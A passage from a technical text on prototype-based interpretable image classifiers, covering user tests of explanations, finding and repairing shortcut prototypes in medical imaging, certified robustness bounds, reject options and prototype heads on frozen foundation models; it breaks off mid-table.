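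When the clinicians in this trial saw prototypes, they ignored model estimates that were better than their own more often than they followed worse ones, so overreliance was not the main problem. The model alone was off by 9.4 days on average, and the clinicians would have been more accurate if they had copied it. Sonographers normally measure the head instead of judging age by eye, which may explain both their large errors and their mixed reactions. Their confidence rose slightly when the prototypes appeared, but their accuracy did not reliably improve.

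In research on other kinds of medical AI, explanations have also helped clinicians in some cases and encouraged over-reliance in others. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) describes a study that deliberately mixed correct and incorrect recommendations, and explanations helped clinicians accept the correct ones and reject the others. The review also found that clinicians sometimes relied on AI too much when they found its explanations highly reassuring or were short of time. A pair of similar-looking scans could reassure clinicians in the same way.

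### Would better prototypes narrow the gap?

Defenders of prototype networks can reply that these studies tested poor prototypes, and that better ones would bring the model's measure of similarity closer to people's. Several findings support this. In the comparison by Davoodi and colleagues, TesNet had both the most acceptable prototypes and the most convincing matches. Hoffmann and colleagues found that training on deliberately altered images made ProtoPNet more robust to noise and compression, though less accurate. The pilot by Tomczyk and colleagues also supports this reply.

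Barnett and colleagues note that with too few prototypes, users can't see why a new recording resembles the one displayed, while too many leave the latent space with less structure and may produce duplicates. They also allowed only recordings with at least 20 expert votes to become prototypes, which keeps badly labelled examples from being shown to users but doesn't change what the encoder measures.

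There is still little evidence for the reply. People found ProtoTree's prototypes far more acceptable than ProtoPNet's, but they found its matches less similar. Every later design except TesNet also scored below ProtoPNet on similarity. Making a model robust to compression removes one cause of the gap but leaves others, such as a bias toward backgrounds. Newer encoders may do better, and builders can edit prototypes using people's feedback, but each change needs a new test with people. Automatic scores may not predict the result of that test. For Grad-CAM, Kim and colleagues found almost no relationship between automatic scores and people's confidence in the predictions.

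### How to run such a test

The similarity test is the cheapest and should come first. Participants see a new case and two stored ones, without the model's prediction, and choose the stored case that is more like the new one. One stored case should be the model's match and the other a random member of the same class. If people choose the match no more often than the random case, the display is of little use to them. The test costs little with crowdworkers; one of HIVE's Grad-CAM studies cost $70 for 50 people. For medical images, the participants must be clinicians, because a layperson can't tell which similarities matter.

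The decision test needs the people who will use the system, working under realistic time pressure. Four conditions separate the possible sources of help:

1. the person alone;
2. the person with the model's prediction;
3. the person with the prediction and the matched example;
4. the person with the prediction and a random example of the predicted class.

The difference between the second and third conditions measures the benefit of the explanation. The fourth shows whether the match matters or any textbook picture would help as much. Each participant should see different cases in each condition, in random order, and the cases should rotate between conditions across participants. Otherwise practice favours whichever condition comes last.

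A random sample of cases will contain too few errors. If the model is right 95% of the time, 100 cases will include about five mistakes, and perhaps none in the dangerous class. The builder should add more cases that the model gets wrong, without telling participants how many, and report separately how often people accept correct predictions and how often they accept wrong ones. Weighting those rates by the model's real error rate gives the expected result in use, as in the example of 1,000 cases. This is only an estimate, because people who see many errors during a study may become more suspicious than they would be at work.

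The study also needs enough participants to detect a gain. The ten clinicians in the ultrasound trial varied so much that detecting an average gain of 1.4 days with 80% probability would take about 80 people. The report should include individual results, since an average can hide a group that does worse. It should also give the model's accuracy on its own, because in that trial the clinicians with help did worse than the model alone.

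Asking users what they think of the explanations can't replace these tests. HIVE's participants rated their understanding at 3.8 out of 5 after the task, then lowered it to 3.5 when they saw their scores. They also said that for high-risk uses, they would give up explanations only for a model that was 10.9 percentage points more accurate. People who value explanations this much may welcome a display that makes them worse at catching errors. If participants accept more wrong predictions with the matched pictures than with the prediction alone, and the pictures have no other benefit, the builder should remove them from the display and keep them for auditing.

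## Finding and correcting bad prototypes

Prototypes that don't help users may still help the builder. Before anyone uses the classifier, a person can look through the prototypes and remove those that show something irrelevant. In PIP-Net, removing a prototype means setting its weights to zero, which requires no retraining. Prototype-based language models allow similar edits.

This works only for faults that people can see. Hoffmann and colleagues trained networks on compressed photographs, and the prototypes looked like normal patches of birds, so a reviewer would have approved them.

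### Four kinds of fault

Elhadri and colleagues discuss most of these faults in their survey:

| Fault | What the reviewer sees | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Background | sky, branches or the area outside a patient's body | the score changes with the setting |
| Shortcut | something that accompanies one class in the training data, such as a printed label | the classifier fails when the two no longer occur together |
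| Duplicate | several prototypes that show the same part | the same evidence counts more than once |
| Mixed concepts | one prototype that matches heads in some pictures and wings in others | nobody can tell what a match means |

A model can also use background as a shortcut, as when one species always appears over water. Mixed prototypes need attention first, because a reviewer can't sensibly keep or reject a prototype that is half head and half branch. Elhadri and colleagues point out that two of the repair methods below, ProtoPDebug and R3, depend on each prototype having a single clear meaning.

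### The coloured patches beside benign lesions

Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues (2023) give the clearest example of removal in *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*. They trained PIP-Net to tell malignant from benign skin lesions on a public collection of photographs. Half of the benign photographs contain colour calibration charts, and none of the malignant ones do, so a network can use a chart as evidence that a lesion is benign.

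The researchers knew about this bias in advance and had masks that outlined the patches. They flagged a prototype if at least 20% of the places where it responded overlapped a patch, which identified 43 prototypes. Without masks, a person could have looked through all 119 prototypes that had nonzero weight.

The network's reliance on the patches was measured using photographs of malignant lesions with a coloured patch pasted in. The test was then repeated with the weights of the flagged prototypes set to zero.

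| Photographs | Classified correctly before | Classified correctly after |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant | 67.0% | 69.3% |
| Malignant with a pasted patch | 9.1% | 65.7% |
| Benign with a patch | 100% | 99.9% |
| Benign without a patch | 95.6% | 93.8% |

Before the repair, the network would have missed most cancers if a patch was in the picture. The ordinary test did not reveal this because patches in the test images also appeared only beside benign lesions. Removing the shortcut lowered overall accuracy on that test from 94.1% to 93.5%. The repaired network found about 8 more of the 361 cancers in the test set but raised about 27 more false alarms. It still missed roughly 111 cancers, so removing the shortcut did not make it safe to use.

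In a second case, Nauta and colleagues found that 20 of the 42 prototypes for hip fracture responded only to a type of X-ray view that the hospital takes of immobile emergency-room patients, who often have a fracture. When the researchers disabled those prototypes, the network had little else to rely on and gave a score of zero to about half of the images with that view. Abstaining is safer than guessing from the type of view, but those patients would still need someone else to diagnose them.

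Some faults are better fixed by changing the training data. One prototype for ankle fractures showed casts and splints, which appear in follow-up X-rays that the hospital had meant to exclude. Removing those images and retraining stops the network from learning to treat casts and splints as signs of a fracture.

### Why deletion alone can fail

Deleting a prototype leaves the encoder unchanged. Since the encoder mixes information from across the picture, a prototype that seems to show the lesion may also respond to the patch beside it. After the repair, the skin-lesion network recognised 69.3% of cancers without a patch and 65.7% with one. This small difference may be because some remaining prototypes respond to the patch, or because the pasted patch hides useful skin.

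Deleting bad prototypes also works only if the remaining ones are good. In *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022) studied networks trained on bird photographs, with a coloured square added to the photographs of some species. In a later version of the paper, they show a species whose two prototypes had both learned the square, so deleting them would have left the species with no prototypes. When they added a penalty that made the prototypes differ, one learned the square and the other learned something useless. The square already gave the right answer in training, so learning about the bird would have done little to improve the network's training performance.

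A builder can test for a surviving shortcut in three ways:

- Paste the shortcut into pictures of the other class, and paste a plain grey shape of the same size into copies. If the shortcut changes more classifications than the grey shape does, the network still uses it.
- Cover the shortcut in pictures that contain it, and check whether accuracy falls.
- Record how much each remaining prototype's score changes in both tests. This shows which prototypes respond to the shortcut, even if their pictures look innocent.

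*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* similarly concludes that, in models that classify through named concepts, correcting concepts one case at a time doesn't remove a shortcut learned from biased data. Its method removes the unwanted concepts, then uses expert feedback to label individual training examples and retrains the model with techniques that counter the bias.

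### ProtoPDebug: forgetting and remembering

ProtoPDebug, the method that Bontempelli and colleagues propose, retrains the network with a record of what the reviewer rejected. For each prototype, the reviewer sees the 5 or 10 training pictures that match it best and marks matches as bad or especially good. The program cuts out the marked regions and encodes them. Bad regions go on a forbidden list, for one class or for all, and good ones go on a list to keep. Training then adds two terms to ProtoPNet's usual loss:

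forgetting = (1/v) Σ max s(p, f)

remembering = −(1/v) Σ min s(p, g)

The sums run over the v classes, s is the similarity, p is any prototype of the class, f is any forbidden region and g is any region to keep. Suppose a class has two prototypes, with similarities of 3.5 and 0.7 to a forbidden branch. The forgetting term lowers the 3.5. If their similarities to an approved head are 3.0 and 0.4, the remembering term raises the 0.4. The remembering term therefore pulls every prototype of the class towards every approved region, which could create duplicates, so it needs a low weight. Bontempelli and colleagues turned it off for birds and gave it a weight of 0.01 late in their X-ray experiment, where the forgetting term had a weight of 200.

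In a test of the method on five bird species whose backgrounds had misled ProtoPNet, a new group of ten lay reviewers judged the patches in each round, taking about six seconds per image. In the first round, 19 of 97 patches showed background. Retraining removed most of these, but the network then began using the sea as evidence for another species. By the third round, only 3 of 78 patches showed background, and reviewers accepted all the prototypes. The average F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, rose from 0.56 to 0.69. One species' score rose from 0.67 to 0.93, but another's rose only from 0.51 to 0.52.

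The X-ray experiment was harder because the network had to recognise COVID-19 in images from different sources than its training data. Its F1 score rose from 0.26 to 0.54. If the score is an average over the two classes, 0.26 is what a program would get by calling every X-ray positive. A score of 0.54 is still far too low for diagnosis. Without the remembering term, the score after the last round would have been 0.40.

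The researchers also switched off projection in these experiments because it tended to move prototypes closer to the shortcut. The picture shown for a prototype is therefore only the closest match to the stored point.

### IAIA-BL: radiologists' outlines

Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) first tried a plain ProtoPNet on mammograms, which was accurate but used medically irrelevant parts of the image. For *IAIA-BL*, they had experts mark the right evidence before training. Their network classifies the edge of a breast mass as circumscribed (clearly defined), indistinct or spiculated (with spikes radiating outwards), then estimates the risk of cancer using only the scores for those three classes.

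A radiologist outlined the relevant part of the edge in just 30 images. For the rest, the program used a rectangle around the mass. The added loss for each image is

Σ ‖m ⊙ Sⱼ‖ (prototypes of the correct class) + Σ ‖Sⱼ‖ (all other prototypes)

Here Sⱼ is the map of similarities to prototype j, and m is 0 inside the marked area and 1 outside it. Suppose a prototype has a similarity of 3 at one place inside the marked area, and similarities of 2 and 1 at two places outside it. If the prototype belongs to the correct class, it adds √(2² + 1²) = 2.24 to the loss. If it belongs to another class, it adds √(3² + 2² + 1²) = 3.74, because it shouldn't respond anywhere.

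The data came from 484 patients at Duke University's hospitals. Of 1,136 images, 516 had one of the three edge types, and 78 of these formed the test set. IAIA-BL classified 83% of the test images correctly (95% confidence interval 75% to 92%). Its average AUC was 0.951, compared with 0.911 for ProtoPNet and 0.947 for a plain network. Part of the gain over ProtoPNet may come from a second change, averaging the best 5% of patches instead of using only the best one. For predicting cancer, its AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.87 for a plain network and 0.91 for radiologists.

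Barnett and colleagues also measured activation precision, the share of the most strongly highlighted pixels that fall in the marked area. For the whole mass, it was 0.94 with IAIA-BL and 0.51 with ProtoPNet. For the outlined edge, it was 0.41 with IAIA-BL and 0.24 with ProtoPNet. IAIA-BL's training penalises highlights outside the marked area, so a better score is expected. The encoder may still bring in evidence from outside that area, and ruling this out requires the deletion and isolation tests described earlier.

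Outlines may also not be worth the extra work. When Bontempelli and colleagues compared the two methods on the coloured squares, ProtoPDebug needed only one mark per square to match a network trained on clean photographs, while IAIA-BL fell short even with outlines for every training image.

### R3: learning from ratings

In *Improving Prototypical Visual Explanations with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining*, Li, Netzorg and colleagues (2023) trained a second network, the "reward model", to predict reviewers' ratings. Six crowdworkers rated each of 700 highlighted bird photographs from 1 to 5, mostly by how much of the highlight fell on the bird. The researchers trained the reward model on 500 of these photographs. On new pairs of photographs with clearly different ratings, it picked the higher-rated one 90% of the time.

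Their method, R3, has three steps. The first, reweighing, moves a prototype to increase the sum of r/(100d² + 1) over the training images of its class, where d² is the squared distance to the closest patch and r is that patch's predicted rating. At d² = 0.01, a patch rated 0.8 contributes 0.4 and one rated 0.2 contributes 0.1, so well-rated patches have more influence on where the prototype moves. A prototype that matches only background has no well-rated patch to move towards, so the second step, reselection, replaces the worst prototypes with random patches that score well enough. It also replaces duplicates within a class. The third step retrains the whole network with ProtoPNet's original loss.

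Across six versions of the network, accuracy was 76% to 80% at the start, fell to between 50% and 63% after the first two steps, and reached 78% to 80% after retraining. Five of the six ended up more accurate than before. Activation precision rose from 73% to 87% on average. The average predicted rating rose from 0.47 to 0.60, but R3 had used the same reward model to choose the prototypes, so people would need to rate the new prototypes to confirm the improvement. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some duplicates remain, and that rating one picture at a time can't reveal a prototype that matches different parts in different pictures.

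### YoursProtoP: splitting mixed prototypes

*Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) addresses that last fault. Its method, YoursProtoP, works on PIP-Net. A program compares the patches that most strongly activate each prototype and looks for separate groups of similar patches. It flags the prototype if it finds two groups with at least two patches each. A person can then label the patches as concept A, concept B or something else.

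To split the prototype, the program copies its channel and trains only the original and the copy. Because PIP-Net's channel values add up to 1 at each patch, a wing patch that scored 0.9 on the mixed channel initially scores 0.47 on each of the two channels. Training adds a loss of −log(score) on the channel chosen for the patch's concept. For the wing patch, this loss starts at 0.75 and falls towards 0 as the wing moves to one channel and the head to the other. Another term keeps both channels from responding to unrelated patches. Finally, the program resets the two channels' class weights and trains those weights briefly.

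Splitting ten prototypes in a bird-image classifier raised their purity from 0.84 to 0.90 and left accuracy at 84.3%. The 54 participants in a user study found most of the flagged prototypes inconsistent and judged 80% to 88% of the split ones more consistent than before. They had labelled the patches themselves, which may have made them favour the split prototypes. On artificial bird images, accuracy fell with more splits, so it is best to split only prototypes that matter to a decision.

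### When the reviewer is wrong

A strange-looking prototype may be useful. In the hip X-rays, one of the two most important fracture prototypes responded to the joint, although the fracture was often slightly below it. Nauta and colleagues suggest that the prototype may detect worn bone, a plausible sign of risk. A reviewer who expected to see a break would have deleted it. R3's rating scale has the same weakness, since crowdworkers may give a low rating to a texture that distinguishes two species.

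When most prototypes are good, even a careful reviewer can delete many of them by mistake. Suppose 100 of 2,000 prototypes are bad and a reviewer misjudges 5% of both the good and the bad ones. The reviewer will reject 95 bad prototypes and 95 good ones. If a second reviewer has the same error rate but makes independent mistakes, and both must agree to reject a prototype, they will reject about 90 bad ones and only 5 good ones. But two reviewers with the same misconception will make the same mistakes. Agreement also depends on the task. In the YoursProtoP study, users' labels agreed 89% of the time for birds but only 50% for cats and dogs.

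Retraining can hide a bad decision, because the network may recover its accuracy by learning another shortcut. To see how much mistaken marks could reduce accuracy, a builder can deliberately reverse a tenth of the marks, repeat the repair and compare accuracy for each class. Bontempelli and colleagues warn that a malicious reviewer could corrupt the model, and advise giving access only to trusted people.

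### How to review a prototype list

1. Save the current model and set aside test images that no reviewer will see. Include images from another site if possible, since a shortcut often holds at only one.
2. Show each prototype with its ten best matches, the full pictures they came from, its class and its weights. Use a drawing method that has passed the faithfulness tests.
3. Start with the prototypes that contribute most to the dangerous classes. Look briefly at those with zero weight as well, since they can reveal problems in the data, such as text in the corner of an X-ray.
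4. Flag likely duplicates by comparing scores across images, and likely mixtures by grouping the matches. Split the mixtures before judging them.
5. Have two qualified people independently mark each prototype "keep", "remove" or "unsure", with a reason. An expert should settle disagreements.
6. Trace every rejected prototype to its cause. Correct the data if the cause is there. Otherwise, delete the prototype if good ones remain for that class, or retrain with a forgetting loss if they don't.
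7. Run the pasting and covering tests, and report missed cases and false alarms for each dangerous class before and after the repair.
8. After any retraining, repeat these tests and review the whole list again, since a new shortcut may have replaced the old one. Restore the saved model if the repair made a dangerous class worse and no one can justify the loss.

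## Refusing unfamiliar inputs and proving robustness

Even after all its prototypes have passed review, a classifier will receive noisy measurements, deliberately altered images and kinds of cases that were missing from its training data. Developers can use the distances between an input and the prototypes to prove that a small change to the input won't alter its label. They can also use these distances to trigger a reject option, a rule that makes the classifier pass a case to a person instead of answering.

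### The margin certificate

Suppose an input is at distance 2 from the nearest prototype of the right class and at distance 5 from the nearest prototype of a wrong class. If the input moves by a distance r in any direction, its distance to any fixed point changes by at most r, by the triangle inequality. The prototype of the right class is then at most 2 + r away, and every prototype of a wrong class is at least 5 − r away. The label stays the same as long as 2 + r < 5 − r, so no change smaller than 1.5 can alter it. In general, the guaranteed radius is half the difference between the two distances.

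*Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms* (Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann, 2020) proved this for a wide family of distances, including the weighted ones that GMLVQ learns. The radius must be computed from plain distances rather than the squared ones in the LVQ cost function, because squared distances don't obey the triangle inequality. Using the squares 25 and 4 would give a false radius of 10.5.

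The bound assumes that one change can move the input straight away from the right prototype and straight towards the wrong one. This is possible only if the input lies on the line between them. With straight-line distance, the boundary between two prototypes is the flat surface halfway between them, and the exact distance to it is

(d⁻² − d⁺²) / (2‖w⁺ − w⁻‖)

If the two prototypes are 6 apart and are the only ones, the exact distance to the boundary is (25 − 4)/(2 · 6) = 1.75. If they are 7 apart, the input lies directly between them and the exact distance is 1.5, the same as the bound. Another wrong prototype could bring the boundary closer, so the program has to check every wrong prototype.

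With one average for each kind of fault, the new pump from the earlier example is 2.06 from the average of the hot pumps and 3.61 from the average of the sound ones. By the bound, its readings would have to shift by at least 0.77 to change the verdict from "faulty" to "sound", and the exact distance is 0.84. If each sensor is accurate to within 0.5, the combined error is at most √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.71, so sensor error alone can't have turned a "sound" verdict into "faulty".

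The certificate guarantees that a small enough change to the input won't change the label, but the label may still be wrong. Such a change can also make a different prototype of the same class the nearest one, and so change which prototype the user sees. To guarantee that the displayed prototype stays the same too, a builder can set the certified radius to half the difference between the input's distances to the two nearest prototypes of any class.

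### Certified accuracy on standard images

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and whose label provably stays the same under any change up to a given size. Saralajew and colleagues trained GLVQ on handwritten digits (MNIST), with pixel values from 0 to 1, and certified it against changes of up to 0.3 in every pixel. Accuracy was 96.3% and certified accuracy was 79.4%. On small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), with changes of up to 8 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, accuracy was 40.7% and certified accuracy was 20.4%.

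Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, replaced the triangle bound with exact calculations for straight-line distance. They also trained prototypes to make the certified radius as large as possible. These are their results on MNIST for changes of up to 1.58 in straight-line distance over the whole image:

| Classifier | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
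|---|---|---|
| GLVQ from 2020, triangle bound | 95.8% | 34.4% |
| The same GLVQ, exact calculation | 95.8% | 67.1% |
| Prototypes trained for a large radius, exact calculation | 97.3% | 73.0% |
| Nearest neighbour, all training images stored | 96.9% | 47.3% |
| Best neural network with a non-random certificate | 97.0% | 62.8% |

The first two rows describe the same classifier, so the older bound understated its robustness by about half. The fourth row is a reason to train prototypes instead of storing every image.

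Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, is the main alternative. On MNIST, it certified 81.8% of images at a radius of 1.5, compared with 75.5% for the trained prototypes. At a radius of 2, it certified 0%, compared with 56.1% for the prototypes. On CIFAR-10, smoothing did far better than the prototypes of Saralajew and colleagues, but it took 15 seconds per image, long enough for GLVQ to certify the whole test set.

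### Why a deep encoder breaks the guarantee

Because pixel distances work badly for photographs, Voráček and Hein also measured distance through a fixed neural network whose distances better match human judgments of similarity. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 80.3%, and certified accuracy was 40.5% for changes up to a set distance in the network's output. But accuracy fell to 49% when an attacker could change each pixel by one step out of 255, and to zero at eight steps.

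The certificate was still valid, because it applies only while the encoder's output stays within a set distance, and a tiny change in pixels can move that output a long way. Noise and compression can change ProtoPNet's matches in the same way. In *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) altered digits so that a prototype network kept the right label while the nearest prototype showed a different digit.

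Limiting how much the encoder can stretch distances would restore the guarantee. If it stretches them by at most a factor L, its Lipschitz constant, a pixel change of size r moves the output by at most L · r. If the margin in latent space is 1.5 and L is 10, no pixel change smaller than 0.15 can alter the label. Khan and colleagues state this as a theorem. Shrinking the encoder's output doesn't help by itself, because dividing every output by ten divides both L and the margin by ten and leaves the guaranteed pixel radius the same.

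For GMLVQ, whose encoder is the matrix Ω, L is easy to calculate. For deep networks, finding the exact value is intractable even with two layers. Khan and colleagues instead use a stretching penalty, which compares each training image with a noisy copy and penalises the encoder if the two outputs are too far apart. Under a strong attack that could change each MNIST pixel by 0.2, GLVQ with this encoder kept 53% accuracy, while every classifier with an ordinary encoder fell to almost zero. On CIFAR-10, the penalty made no difference to the average size of the changes that one of the other attacks needed.

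The penalty pushes the encoder toward the bound but doesn't guarantee that it stays within it. After training, the encoder still exceeded the bound on 25% of the sampled MNIST pairs and 95% of the CIFAR-10 pairs, so the robustness in these results was tested against attacks, not proven. On the larger photographs, multiplying the penalty's weight by 100 cut violations from 98% to 13% of pairs, but accuracy fell from 76% to 31%.

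Surviving an attack is weaker evidence than a certificate because a better attack may succeed. Khan and colleagues cite a retest of 49 published defences in which stronger attacks lowered the reported robustness of all but one, by more than ten percentage points in 13 cases. They also report that in their own early experiments they mistakenly designed the attack to increase the stretching penalty as well as the classification error, which weakened the attack and made the classifier look much more robust than it was.

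### A prototype network with a radial-basis classifier

In December 2024, Saralajew, Rana and colleagues (2024) proved a certificate for a different kind of classifier in *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations*. A radial basis function (RBF) depends only on the distance from a centre. Here each stored component k has a detection score sₖ = exp(−distance/σ), which is 1 for an exact match and falls towards 0. The probability of a class is

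p = Σ bₖ [rₖ sₖ + (1 − rₖ)(1 − sₖ)]

The weights bₖ add up to 1 within each class, and rₖ runs from 0 (the component should be absent) to 1 (it should be present). Suppose a flycatcher should have a pointed beak and should not have a broad one, with equal weights. If the scores for the two beaks are 0.9 and 0.2, the probability of a flycatcher is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.85. Keeping the total weight at 1 prevents a fault found in PIP-Net, which classified a fish crow as a raven because it put a large weight on a weak match.

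The proof again begins with the triangle inequality. If the input moves by r, each detection score rises or falls by at most a factor of exp(r/σ). Consider a classifier that uses only components that should be present, and let P and Q be the probabilities of the right class and its closest rival. P can fall to no less than P · exp(−r/σ), and Q can rise to no more than Q · exp(r/σ). The label therefore stays the same while

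r < (σ/2) · ln(P/Q)

With P = 0.8, Q = 0.2 and σ = 1, the radius is 0.69. Including components that should be absent leads to a quadratic equation, which the paper solves.

This guarantee covers changes to the input only when there is no encoder. With an encoder, it covers changes in latent space instead. In a test on MNIST without an encoder and with changes of up to 1, the network trained for robustness was 87.8% accurate and still classified 62.8% of images correctly under a standard set of attacks, but its certified accuracy was only 15.2%. A small GLVQ classifier was 80.5% accurate, with 59.6% still correct under attack and 32.3% certified. The network's low certified accuracy probably reflects a loose bound more than real weakness, because the proof applies the triangle inequality repeatedly.

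### When to refuse

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to refuse an input. The input may be ambiguous, because it lies where classes meet, or novel, because it is unlike the training data. The simplest rule for novelty refuses any input whose nearest prototype is too far away. For ambiguity, *Explaining Reject Options of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers* (Artelt, Brinkrolf and colleagues, 2022) describes a measure called relative similarity. This is the absolute value of the GLVQ ratio μ, which is calculated from the distances to the nearest prototype and to the nearest prototype of another class. It ranges from 0 on the boundary between classes to 1 at a prototype.

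The next table applies these measures to four inputs, using two prototypes that are 6 apart:

| Input | Distance to nearest prototype | Distance to the other class | Exact distance to boundary | Relative similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 2 | 5 | 1.75 | 0.72 |
| Ambiguous | 3.2 | 3.4 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Unusual | 10 | 16 | 13 | 0.44 |
| Very unusual | 100 | 106 | 103 | 0.06 |

The strangest input has by far the largest certified radius, so a large radius does not show that an input is familiar. Relative similarity is low for both the ambiguous and the very unusual input, but a threshold of 0.3 would still accept the very unusual one. A limit of 4 on the distance to the nearest prototype would reject both strange inputs but accept the ambiguous one. A safety-critical classifier therefore needs both rules, and it should show the person which one caused a refusal.

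A distance threshold that suits one prototype may not suit another, because some prototypes represent tight groups of cases and others represent scattered ones. *Optimum Reject Options for Prototype-based Classification* (Fischer, Hammer and Wersing, 2015) compared a single threshold for the whole classifier with a separate threshold for each prototype. Separate thresholds helped simple classifiers more than advanced ones.

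The costs of errors and referrals determine how strict the ambiguity rule should be. In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for when the probability of error is known. If an error costs 1,000 and a referral costs 50, the classifier should refer any case with more than a 5% chance of error. The cost of an error may also depend on the verdict. If missing a fault costs 1,000 and a needless repair costs 100, the limit is 5% for "sound" verdicts and 50% for "faulty" ones.

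Fischer and colleagues point out that builders seldom know the true probability of error and that costs may change. Builders can instead try several thresholds on held-out cases. Suppose each error costs 1,000 and each referral costs 50. A classifier that refers nothing and makes 40 errors in 1,000 cases costs 40,000. One threshold refers 100 cases and leaves 10 errors, which costs 15,000. A stricter one refers 300 and leaves 6, which costs 21,000, so the first is better, assuming that the person always gets referred cases right. *Classification with Reject Option*, a 2025 paper, recommends no single threshold but describes the usual plot of error rate against referral rate, which lets a hospital compare the error rates at referral rates its staff could handle.

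The margin certificate can also serve as a reject rule against attacks. If an input's certified radius exceeds the largest change an attacker could make, the unaltered original must have had the same label. Refusing everything else blocks every such attack, but on MNIST with pixel changes of 0.3, the rule also refused about 20% of genuine digits. Many of the refused nines were close to a prototype of a four.

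### Explaining a refusal

Artelt and colleagues explain a refusal by finding the smallest change to the input that would have avoided it. They measure the size of a change by adding up the absolute changes to the features, which favours altering only a few.

Suppose a pump has a vibration reading of 2 and a temperature of 5.6. Its relative similarity is 0.13, so a classifier with a threshold of 0.3 refuses to classify it. The explanation is that the classifier would have labeled the pump faulty at a temperature of about 5.85. An engineer who reads this knows that measuring the temperature again could resolve the uncertainty.

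The smallest change may describe an impossible case, since the basic method doesn't check whether the feature values can occur together. The method also suits tables much better than photographs, where the smallest change would be a set of scattered pixels. When the classifier refuses an input because it is unfamiliar, it is more useful to show the nearest stored case and list the measurements that differ most.

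### Deep k-nearest neighbours

A classifier can also use the layers of an ordinary neural network to look for unfamiliar inputs. In 2018, Nicolas Papernot and Patrick McDaniel proposed deep k-nearest neighbours, which finds the training cases closest to an input at every layer. For each possible label, it counts how many of these neighbours have a different label, then compares that count with the counts for a separate set of correctly labelled cases.

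Five neighbours at each of four layers make 20 in all. If 3 of them disagree with the label and 40% of the comparison cases had at least 3 disagreements, the label's credibility is 0.40. If 14 disagree and only 1% of the comparison cases had at least that many, the credibility is 0.01, and the system should refuse the input.

Deep k-nearest neighbours measures whether an input's nearest neighbours agree on a class, not how far away they are. An unfamiliar input therefore gets high credibility if its neighbours all belong to one class. A determined attacker can also alter an input to change its neighbours, and Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann cite the method among the defences that later attacks broke. Newer detectors use the distance to the neighbours instead. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists several, along with prototype methods that suppress misleading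 features or add an artificial prototype for unfamiliar inputs.

### Strange inputs that land near a prototype

Saralajew, Rana and colleagues explain why prototype networks are often good at detecting unfamiliar inputs. In a standard RBF network, an input far from every centre gets nearly equal probabilities for all classes, so the network's confidence is low. But this works only if the encoder places unfamiliar inputs far from the centres, which it may not do.

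An encoder can discard the features that make an input unfamiliar. If GMLVQ puts all its weight on temperature, a pump with normal temperature and a vibration reading of 10 is at distance zero from the average for sound pumps. Limiting how far an encoder stretches distances doesn't prevent this, because an encoder that maps every input to the same point meets any such limit.

The scoring rule can have the same effect. With ProtoPNet's best-match scoring, one wing-like patch on a car can produce a high score. An X-ray of a disease missing from the training data may match a stored image because both show the same view. In the RBF network with absent components, a blank image has detection scores near 0, so a class that the network recognises mainly by which components are absent can score close to 1.

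Builders should test with several kinds of unfamiliar input. Photographs of unrelated objects are the easiest to detect. A harder and more realistic test is to leave out one known class, train on the rest, and count how many cases from that class the classifier accepts. The tests should also include blank, blurred and wrongly rotated images, and a person should look at the accepted inputs with the highest scores.

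Builders should weight these results by how often unfamiliar inputs occur. The PIP-Net trained on cats and dogs accepted 95% of pet pictures and 12.9% of bird pictures. At those rates, if it received 9,900 pictures of pets and 100 of birds, it would refuse 495 pets and 87 birds, so 85% of the refusals would be of familiar animals. Staff who review mostly false alarms may start approving refused inputs without looking, so the builder should also measure how well staff handle them.

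## Using large pretrained vision models

Builders rarely train an encoder from scratch. Many now start from a vision foundation model, a network trained on a very large collection of images and reused for many tasks. DINOv2, for example, was trained on images alone, and CLIP on images with captions. Builders usually freeze the encoder and train only a small classifier, called a head, on top of it. The usual baseline is a linear head, which computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the encoder's outputs.

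### Three ways to grow

A classifier can have more classes, a larger encoder or more stored examples, and each kind of growth has its own cost.

With ten prototypes per class, as in ProtoPNet, the 1,000 classes of ImageNet would give people 10,000 prototypes to review, five times as many as the bird dataset. The reviewers who tested ProtoPDebug took about six seconds per image. At that speed, looking at ten matches for every prototype would take about 33 hours for the bird dataset and 167 hours for ImageNet.

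A larger encoder makes the similarity between two images harder to explain, even though the number of prototypes stays the same. Three versions of DINOv2 have 21, 86 and 300 million weights, and nobody can interpret the weights of even the smallest.

Searches take longer as the number of stored examples grows. At 1,024 numbers per image, ImageNet's 1.28 million training images take up about 5.2 gigabytes, and comparing a new image with all of them takes 1.3 billion multiplications. A billion stored images would need about a trillion, so programs use an index that finds close neighbours without checking every image but sometimes misses the closest one. The examples displayed are still the ones the classifier used, but they shouldn't be labelled as the nearest.

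### Prototype heads on frozen encoders

*ProtoS-ViT* (Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues, 2024) builds a prototype network on a frozen vision transformer. Their next model, ProtoFM, described in *Tell me why* (Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues, 2025), trains only about 1.3 million weights. A small network first converts the encoder's patch vectors into a new space. The model then computes the cosine similarity between each patch and each prototype, averages the k highest values for each prototype, and multiplies that average by a class weight that can't be negative. For example, if k is 3 and a prototype's best matches score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the average is 0.8, and a weight of 5 adds 4 to the class total.

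All classes share one set of prototypes, which keeps the set small.

| Task | Encoder | ProtoFM | Linear head | Prototypes per decision | Prototypes in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
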